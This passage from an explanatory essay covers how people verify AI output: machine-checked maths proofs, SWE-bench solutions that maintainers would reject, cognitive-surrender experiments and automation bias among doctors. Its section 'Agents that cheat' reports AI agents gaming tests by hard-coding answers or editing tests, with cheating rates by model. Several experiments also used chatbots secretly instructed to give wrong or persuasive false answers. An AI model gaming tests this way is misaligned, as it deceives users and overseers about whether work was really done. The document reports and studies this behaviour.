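Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 of the 32 solutions were already in earlier papers. A person also has to judge whether a result matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems for testing models, sorted by significance based on mathematicians' opinions.

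Some leading mathematicians think the race to solve problems misses the point of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a good sign that someone had found a new idea. Others then spent years simplifying and teaching the idea, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a large number of correct answers, released in a rush, will break this link between solutions and understanding.

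In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. For example, no individual understands the whole human proof of the classification of finite simple groups. On this view, a machine-checked proof that nobody understands is one more tool. Nguyen works for a company competing in AI, but his observation about existing practice is correct. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most, but objects that universities and journals have always rewarded people for producing results. He also doubts that AI will become excellent only at proving theorems.

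The two Claude proofs support different sides. Nobody can yet explain why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis works, and Alpöge himself admits he has little mastery of the theory behind its decisive steps. The proof about invariant subspaces is short enough to read, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a walkthrough of it within days. An AI-written proof can therefore advance human understanding, but it can also pass a checker without doing so.

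How much to delegate depends on what the person wants from the answer. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula holds for every input can use a checked proof without reading it. A mathematician who hopes to apply the proof's method to other problems has to understand the proof, or find someone who does.

Haste could also harm the tools everyone relies on. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large formalisation effort but warns that one done badly would probably do lasting damage. For instance, a flawed definition in a shared library could affect every theorem later built on it.

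### Programs that pass their tests

Programmers usually check software with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Suppose a program has to identify leap years, and its tests cover 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all four tests but wrongly calls 2100 a leap year. A proof that the program is correct would have to cover every year, including 2100.

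Programmers can sometimes have such a proof. *Lean*, by Lean's creator de Moura (2026), describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, in Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Compression suits this approach because its main requirement, that unpacking a compressed file must return the original, is easy to state exactly. It is much harder to state exactly what makes a website work well. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application written in Lean, where tests still define what the application must do and proofs cover only a few parts.

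In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and it counts a model's solution as correct if it passes the tests. METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written solutions from three of the projects. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

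The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were poorly written, and others broke another part of the program or failed to solve the problem properly. On average, the share that maintainers would accept was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed.

METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that their projects had previously accepted, and they approved only 68%. The estimate that they would reject half of the passing AI solutions already allows for this inconsistency. The comparison still put the models at some disadvantage, because they had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise the work. Newer models probably do better, but the tests still do not measure, for example, whether the next programmer will be able to understand the code.

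### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In the leap year example, it could write a program that only stores the right answers for the four tested years. If it can edit the tests, it could change them to match its program's output.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing rates of this behaviour in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It ran agents through 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which they cheated. The last column below is an illustration that assumes honest runs pass half the time and cheating runs always pass.

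| Model | Runs with cheating | Passes due to cheating, under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 15% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 77% |

If c is the share of runs with cheating and h is the share of honest runs that pass, cheating accounts for c / (c + (1 − c)·h) of all passes. This share grows as tasks get harder, because fewer honest runs succeed. If only one honest run in ten passed, the share of Claude Fable 5.2's passes due to cheating would rise from 8% to 30%. A passed test is therefore the weakest evidence on the hardest tasks, where it may impress users most.

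The scenarios come from Gray Swan's own safety tests, so the rates may be quite different in everyday programming. Still, the differences between models are too large to ignore. A passed test is good evidence from GPT-6.2 Astra but poor evidence from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and you can't tell which it is from the result alone.

Lean is harder to cheat because a person can fix the statement in advance and run the proof through checkers that the agent does not control. Programmers can similarly hide some tests from the agent and prevent it from editing the rest. Hidden tests would expose the program that stores four answers, but they would not catch most of the badly written code that METR's maintainers rejected. Someone who knows the project still has to read the code to find those problems.

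## Reasoning puzzles answered with a chatbot's help

A proof checker rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can reject it too, but has to stop and examine it first. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people do this with short puzzles of the following type:

*A bat and a ball together cost $1.10. The bat is $1 more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball?*

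A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone can catch a wrong answer in seconds by adding the two prices, while mistakes in a translation or a court filing are rarely so easy to catch.

The puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, and people who solve it have usually questioned their first thought. The originals are now famous, so Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles.

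Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning that happens outside the brain in an AI system. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, a person hands over one step but stays in charge of the reasoning. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a person who works out that the ball's price must satisfy x + (x + 1) = 1.10 and asks a chatbot to solve the equation is offloading, while a person who pastes in the puzzle and copies the answer is surrendering. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction with calculators, which do the arithmetic but leave the person to decide what to calculate.

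### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In the first study, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with a chat window running the 2024 model GPT-4o. Those with the chat window could ask the model anything or ignore it, and typed their own final answers. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to present either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short justification. On any other subject it behaved normally.

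The researchers chose the chatbot's answers, so the results depend less on the model's age than most of the figures on summaries or translation do. Participants could choose whether to use the chat window, which also made the experiment more realistic. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant.

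People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Participants never opened the chat for a little under half of the puzzles, and both figures include those puzzles. When they did open it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

These numbers are consistent if people who ignored the chatbot did about as well as people who never had one. People who consulted it would then have solved about 93% of the puzzles when it was right and 19% when it was wrong.

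The 79.8% makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. People working alone got about 54% of the puzzles wrong, compared with about 81% for people who consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice. The advice therefore caused roughly 27 wrong answers in every 100, about a third of the number that followed it. In the flight simulator, by contrast, the aid caused nearly all of the aided students' omission errors.

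### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second study, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which measured how well they did alone. About half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, 32.6% of those with the time limit and 46.9% of the others found the answer. The time limit did not increase use of the chatbot, which people opened for 49.9% of the puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without it.

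Across all participants, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, both with right advice from the chatbot and without AI. Right advice raised people's scores but did not make them less sensitive to the time limit. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude that right advice buffered the effect of time pressure. Hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice did solve 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, far more than unhurried people solved alone. Hurried people who received wrong advice rejected it and found the right answer only 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less often than people without a limit. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which explains some of these losses.

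In the third study, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious in general.

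Even so, wrong advice lowered the paid participants' accuracy more. They solved 64.2% of puzzles alone and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a drop of about 19 points. The unpaid participants' accuracy fell about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. The paid group rejected more bad advice, but they also had more right answers to lose. Each person attempted only one puzzle alone, so the comparison is rough.

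The paid participants also received feedback, so the study cannot show whether the payment or the feedback helped. Two later groups of researchers separated them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions and got 17% right, compared with 5.44 questions and 10% for unpaid participants with access to AI. Small payments therefore helped, but the paid participants still did much worse than unpaid people without AI, who got 28% right.

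In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right. Students were, on average, 95% sure of that answer.

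Students who were told the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the model 67% of the time if it had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, 38% gave in to the model with the good record and 48% to the one with the bad record, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four conversations with a model that was wrong every time had not taught them to distrust it. Most people who use chatbots at work are more like the students without feedback, since nobody tells them after each answer whether it was right.

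### Confidence, trust and intelligence

In Shaw and Nave's laboratory study, people with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, and people without it at 65.3. Half the advice was wrong, and receiving more wrong answers did not noticeably reduce confidence. Without the chatbot, people's confidence already exceeded their accuracy by about 20 points, and with it the gap was about 26. In the study with payment and feedback, people rated their confidence after every puzzle and were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

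Marcoccia and colleagues found a larger effect. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Participants could also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave had not measured. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. Declining also matters outside the laboratory, because a person who admits to not knowing may look for a better source.

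People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to. Shaw and Nave report odds ratios of 3.47 for trust and 0.23 for fluid intelligence per standard deviation. If an average participant followed wrong advice 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), someone one standard deviation higher in trust would follow it about 93% of the time, and someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence about 48%.

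The finding on trust is the more consistent of the two. In the study with the time limit, trust again predicted who followed the chatbot, but fluid intelligence did not. Fluid intelligence appeared to protect people only when the researchers pooled all their data. It is less clear that trust causes people to follow advice. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar correlation found by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, whose participants accepted more advice from ChatGPT if they credited it with more knowledge and reasoning ability. Participants who believed it had emotions accepted slightly less.

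### How accurate the model has to be

The joint-accuracy formula from the flight simulator, A = p·k + (1 − p)·r, can be used to work out when access to a chatbot helps. In the laboratory study, the model's accuracy p was 0.5, k (people's score with right advice) was 0.710 and r (their score with wrong advice) was 0.315. A was therefore about 51%, compared with the 45.8% that people scored alone, so access to the chatbot raised the average score even though it got half the puzzles wrong.

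If a is the share people solve alone, access to the model starts to help when

p = (a − r) / (k − r)

For the laboratory study this is (0.458 − 0.315) / (0.710 − 0.315), or about 36%. The table shows the same calculation for the study with payment and feedback, and the score each group would get with a model that is right 95% of the time.

| Group | Alone | Right advice | Wrong advice | Break-even model accuracy | Score with a 95% accurate model |
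|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% | 69% |
| Later study, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% | 67% |
| Later study, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% | 79% |

The break-even accuracy is higher for people who do better alone. A model that is right 45% of the time would help the unpaid group and harm the paid one.

With the 95% accurate model, the laboratory group would score 69%, while someone who asked about every puzzle and copied every answer would score 95%. The group would lose about 28 of its 31 missing points on puzzles the model got right, mostly because people had not consulted it, and only about 3 on puzzles it got wrong. With a model this accurate, people would lose far more points on these puzzles by not consulting the chatbot than by accepting its wrong answers.

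This does not settle whether surrender is wise, because instead of working alone, a person could copy the chatbot's answer and then add up the two prices to check it. The check takes a few seconds and would catch nearly all of the remaining 5% of errors, so it is worth doing even if the model is excellent.

The user also has to know how accurate the model is on the kind of question being asked. Suppose a model correctly answers all 93 of the easy questions in a set of 100, but only two of the seven hard ones. Its accuracy is 95% overall but 29% on the hard questions, which is below the laboratory group's break-even point. Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions were like those hard questions for Step 3.5 Flash.

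The 69% figure also depends on k and r staying the same with a better model, although people would probably consult it more and question it less.

### Did people really surrender?

The most common objection to the experiments is that the error rate was artificial. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, which excerpts a report by Ars Technica, points out that the chatbot was wrong half the time. Left to itself, GPT-4o would probably have solved most of the puzzles. People who knew chatbots from everyday use had good reason to expect correct answers more than half the time, and unless they received feedback, nobody told them that this chatbot was less accurate. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what happens when a chatbot is wrong, but they cannot show how often chatbots are wrong or whether people were foolish to believe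 this one.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design avoids this problem because following advice that was nearly always wrong cannot have been sensible delegation. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person knew at the time, and the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Some leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, except the hardest one, so someone used to those models would have had reason to expect a right answer.

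Shaw and Nave's results also don't show how much people thought before following the advice. Across the three studies, they looked at the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice. They classed 73.2% of these as surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because the person rejected the advice and answered correctly. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but were still wrong. This method cannot distinguish people who copied the answer at once from those who read the justification carefully and found it convincing, or from those who had already thought of 10 cents and took the chatbot's answer as confirmation.

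For the same reason, the results are weak evidence for a third system of thought. Shaw and Nave argue that this System 3 is now as influential as intuition and deliberation, according to Wharton (2026), the business school where both work. Automation bias predicts much the same behaviour without a new system. Shaw and Nave reply that surrender is broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether, but their main results measure people's answers rather than their thinking.

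No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments exactly. Shaw and Nave ran an online version of the laboratory study with 81 people to check that the results carried over. The closest outside tests are the film questions and the physics questions, and both support the central finding that people often accept wrong answers from a chatbot. In the physics experiment, students gave up correct answers they had felt sure of, so the chatbot did not just confirm mistakes they would have made anyway. But GPT-4.5 had instructions to persuade them with any argument it could, true or false, and an ordinary chatbot has no such instructions.

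### Deferring to chatbots, experts and books

People also accept what doctors, encyclopaedias and well-informed friends tell them, usually without checking, and this isn't generally called surrender. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) applies a standard from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Under this standard, a source may count as an authority on a question if a rational person would judge it more likely to answer correctly than they would be alone. A chatbot that solves 95% of the puzzles easily meets this standard for someone who solves 46%.

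Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. But they worry that people may not notice when they have deferred, or why. This worry seems justified, because people in their experiments were as confident in the chatbot's wrong answers as in its right ones.

People seem to defer more readily to a chatbot than to another person. In Jones and colleagues' final experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5, released in August 2025, or another participant, and the researchers did not tell people which. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people adopted GPT-5's answer, while 50% adopted the human's. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and 94% of the people who talked to it guessed that it was an AI. But the human advisers had no special knowledge of the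 subject, and the researchers had told many of them to argue for answers they did not believe. The result might have been different if the human adviser had been an expert, such as a physics teacher.

An expert's authority is also usually limited to one field. A patient who trusts a cardiologist on heart valves would not expect the same reliability on tax law, and the cardiologist would probably decline to give tax advice. A chatbot answers both kinds of question in the same tone, so the user has to work out where it is reliable.

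In the interview with Dolan, Shaw advises people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. This at least lets them compare their answer with the chatbot's and look again if the two disagree. But Jones and colleagues' students had all answered before the conversations began, and without feedback, more than a third of them still abandoned a right answer they had been almost certain of.

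## Medical diagnosis by doctors and by the public

Doctors should be harder to mislead than people solving puzzles with a chatbot, because they know the subject and routinely weigh doubtful information from referral letters, test results and patients' own accounts. But a wrong diagnosis is much harder to spot than two prices that don't add up, and doctors usually have little time to check. They can also overrule a model that is right.

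Researchers usually study both mistakes with vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, medical history, examination and test results.

### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reports a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. For each patient, they could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, or ignore it and use their usual references. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six.

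Three other doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

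The 14-point gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases contained one. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with wrong recommendations was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the gap among those who consulted it was about 40 points.

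The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from the harm done by wrong advice and how much from the lack of right advice. Suppose doctors working alone would have scored 60% on the three flawed cases, and they scored 85% with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. Wrong advice would then have lowered their score by only 3 points, and the other 25 points of the gap would reflect the lack of right advice. Some harm is likely, however. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

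Doctors still over-relied on AI after 20 hours of training. All 44 had taken the training, so the trial also cannot show whether it reduces over-reliance.

### Is the effect special to automation?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that its result is the well-known effect of wrong information on diagnosis and is not specific to automation. A doctor may also follow a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter. The objection is sound because every false suggestion in the trial came from the same source, so the researchers could not compare its effect with that of another source.

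A better design would give doctors identical text and change only its stated source, because length and style also persuade people. Some doctors would be told that the recommendation came from an AI system and others that it came from a senior colleague, with right and wrong versions of each, and a further group would get no advice. If doctors scored 70% without advice, 55% with wrong advice attributed to a colleague and 50% with the same advice attributed to an AI, then 15 points of the 20-point drop would be due to wrong advice in general and 5 to the AI label. Jones and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with human advisers did not use identical text.

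Researchers could also add an aid that does not flag a dangerous finding. If participants then miss the finding, wrong information cannot be the cause, because the aid gave none. Automation bias includes these omission errors, so it is a broader concept than the one Zwaan and colleagues say the trial failed to isolate.

The best remedy depends on why doctors accept wrong diagnoses from AI. If they trust AI too much, a warning about AI might help. If any plausible suggestion would sway them as much, hospitals would do better to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see any other.

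### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for every doctor. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a red, amber or green signal for each recommendation. The signal was based on the average of scores from three models from different families.

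Doctors with the reminders and signals scored 7.6 points higher than those without. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the harm in the earlier trial. Because the doctors saw both aids together, it is impossible to tell which one worked. The signals seem more likely to have helped because, unlike the word "Verify" in the flight simulator, they showed doctors which cases to look at again.

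The score covers all of the doctors' written reasoning, so part of the gain may have come from doctors who trusted a correct recommendation more because its light was green. That would be useful, but it would not be a reduction in automation bias.

Planted errors are probably also easier for other models to detect than natural ones. A researcher who inserts a wrong diagnosis usually replaces an answer that most models would get right, so the three other models are likely to disagree with it. When a case is hard enough that ChatGPT gets it wrong without a planted error, the other models may get it wrong too, and the light would then be green beside a wrong answer. AI judges had this problem with translations.

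### Estimates that drift towards the machine's

Pathologists routinely estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts do this for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was an image-recognition program rather than a language model, and the researchers did not plant its errors. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

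The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. Experts switched from a correct answer of their own to the AI's wrong one in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one in 29. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because the count changes only when an estimate crosses 25%, however much closer to the truth it moves.

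The 7% is hard to compare with other figures. It includes images on which the AI was right or the expert started out wrong, so experts who started out right switched to the AI's wrong answer more than 7% of the time. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, and people's estimates vary from one fortnight to the next, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

The same experiment measured anchoring, the tendency for a number people have seen to shift their later estimates towards it. On average, the experts' final estimates were about halfway between their earlier estimates and the AI's. Someone who had first said 20% and then saw 40% would typically answer about 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that meeting an adviser halfway is often sensible, but the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though less far. Harmful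 reversals were no more frequent under the time limit, but their average error was larger, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have made the radiologists less careful, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% when the suggestions were correct. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

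More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from older research that experts are as susceptible to automation bias as beginners. These two studies suggest that this is too pessimistic for medical images, although the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists still fell by 37 percentage points.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

The opposite worry began with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients' records. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone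 scored 92%. Doctors with the model took 519 seconds per case and those without it 565, which was not a significant difference either.

The tool could have raised these doctors' scores by 18 points but raised them by 2. One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote detailed instructions that made GPT-4 take the lead. It analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, listing where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised every proposed diagnosis. Seventy doctors used it on the same six vignettes between December 2024 and January 2025.

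Everett and colleagues also tested whether doctors should see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. The 27 doctors who saw it first averaged 85%. The other 43 averaged 75% on their own, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The 3-point difference in final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the parts that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

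That result seems to contradict Shaw's advice to form one's own answer before asking an AI, but this trial had no planted errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%. When advice is that good, being swayed by it improves the score. If errors had been planted, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first might well have done worse.

Another drawback of asking the AI second is that the doctor's answers can sway the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the model did, even though the model was told to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should form a diagnosis first but keep it out of the chat until the model has answered.

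| Task and model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Treatment decisions, five cases, GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnosis, 302 difficult cases, PaLM 2 (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Diagnosis, six cases, customised GPT-4, doctor first (2026) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
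| Diagnosis, six cases, customised GPT-4, AI first (2026) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The top three rows come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* and the other two from Everett and colleagues. The last column is the doctors' gain with AI divided by the gain they would have made by copying the AI. This ratio varies so much that under-reliance cannot be a fixed trait of doctors. But doctors with AI did not do better than the AI alone in any of the rows.

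Everett and colleagues credit their improvement on the 2024 trial to the design of the tool, since GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials. But their doctors were also more used to AI (only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial), and no group used the ordinary chatbot for comparison. The 43 doctors who answered first also got a second look at each case, which might have raised their scores without any AI. Their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, or about 8%.

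### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. It argues from such results that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors at the thinking parts of medicine, even when the doctors use AI. If so, doctors who stay to correct the AI's errors would make care worse.

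Suppose that a model diagnoses 92% of cases correctly and a doctor 74%, and that their errors are unrelated. Only the model will be right in about 24% of cases, and only the doctor in about 6%. When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore the model four times out of five. If the doctor cannot tell these cases apart and sides with their own view in half of them, the pair will lose about 12 points and gain about 3 compared with the model alone, for a joint score of about 83%.

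The essay also gives reasons to expect that doctors will choose badly and that the gap will grow, summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). People often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so most. Models are also improving quickly, while doctors who lean on AI may lose skill, as some endoscopists seem to have done. The essay cites pooled results from other fields on teams of people and AI, as well as chess, where programs alone had overtaken even the best human-program pairs by 2017. It predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" medical tasks by 2030.

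The evidence cited for medical AI is uneven. In one comparison, an AI system from Microsoft diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A small trial from 2023 is more persuasive because it followed real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it. Insulin is a favourable case for AI because a patient's blood sugar shows within days whether the dose is right.

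Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Prasad, an oncologist who wrote a commentary on the essay, replies that many who write in *JAMA* profit from what they recommend. He thinks it entirely possible that doctors who override AI will harm patients, but sees little value in arguing about when that will happen.

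The American Medical Association disagrees with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, but their preference does not show whether a doctor or an LLM would treat them better.

### What a written case leaves out

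*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, doctors needed only to read the referral letter and question the patient to reach the diagnosis they finally accepted. Most of the work of diagnosis was finding out what was wrong from someone who did not know which details mattered. Whoever writes a vignette has already done that work by asking the questions, discarding the irrelevant answers and checking that the remaining facts agree.

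In a trial with vignettes, the doctor and the model read the same text, so the doctor can improve on the model only by reasoning better. In a clinic, the doctor might also notice that the patient is short of breath, or learn that the drug list is out of date. The doctor would then correct the model mainly in cases where it had bad information, and those corrections would be right far more often than one time in five.

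A reader's comment below Prasad's article makes this argument and adds a finding from 2025. When researchers planted one false detail in clinical material, leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their outputs. Models thus have much the same weakness that Qazi's team found in doctors. The finding also fits the view of Zwaan and colleagues that wrong information misleads whoever reads it.

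Some AI systems have done well when they had to gather the findings themselves. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a study in which a Google model questioned actors playing patients and put the right diagnosis first in 78% of 159 consultations, compared with 66% for family doctors. The doctors had to work by text chat, which they were not used to. The actors had learned their symptoms from a script, whereas real patients may forget a symptom, play it down or not connect it with the illness. According to the comment on Prasad's article, the same system reached only 56% with a hundred real patients. The comment does not give a score for doctors seeing the same patients, so the score may be lower because these patients were harder to diagnose.

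Another study tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, on the records of real emergency patients. The models decided which information to request and reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for doctors. But the patients' side of the conversation came from their discharge summaries, which a doctor had written after making the diagnosis. In a third study, OpenAI's o1 gave second opinions on 76 real emergency cases and was right or nearly right in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for doctors. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the reply to Qazi's trial, told Narang (2026) that the models' performance holds up on real clinical data, but that this does not mean deploying them makes a difference to patients. He compared the model to a second set of eyes.

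A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee that the patient gets better. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved how staff recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure. Ranji calls for trials that compare outcomes for real patients.

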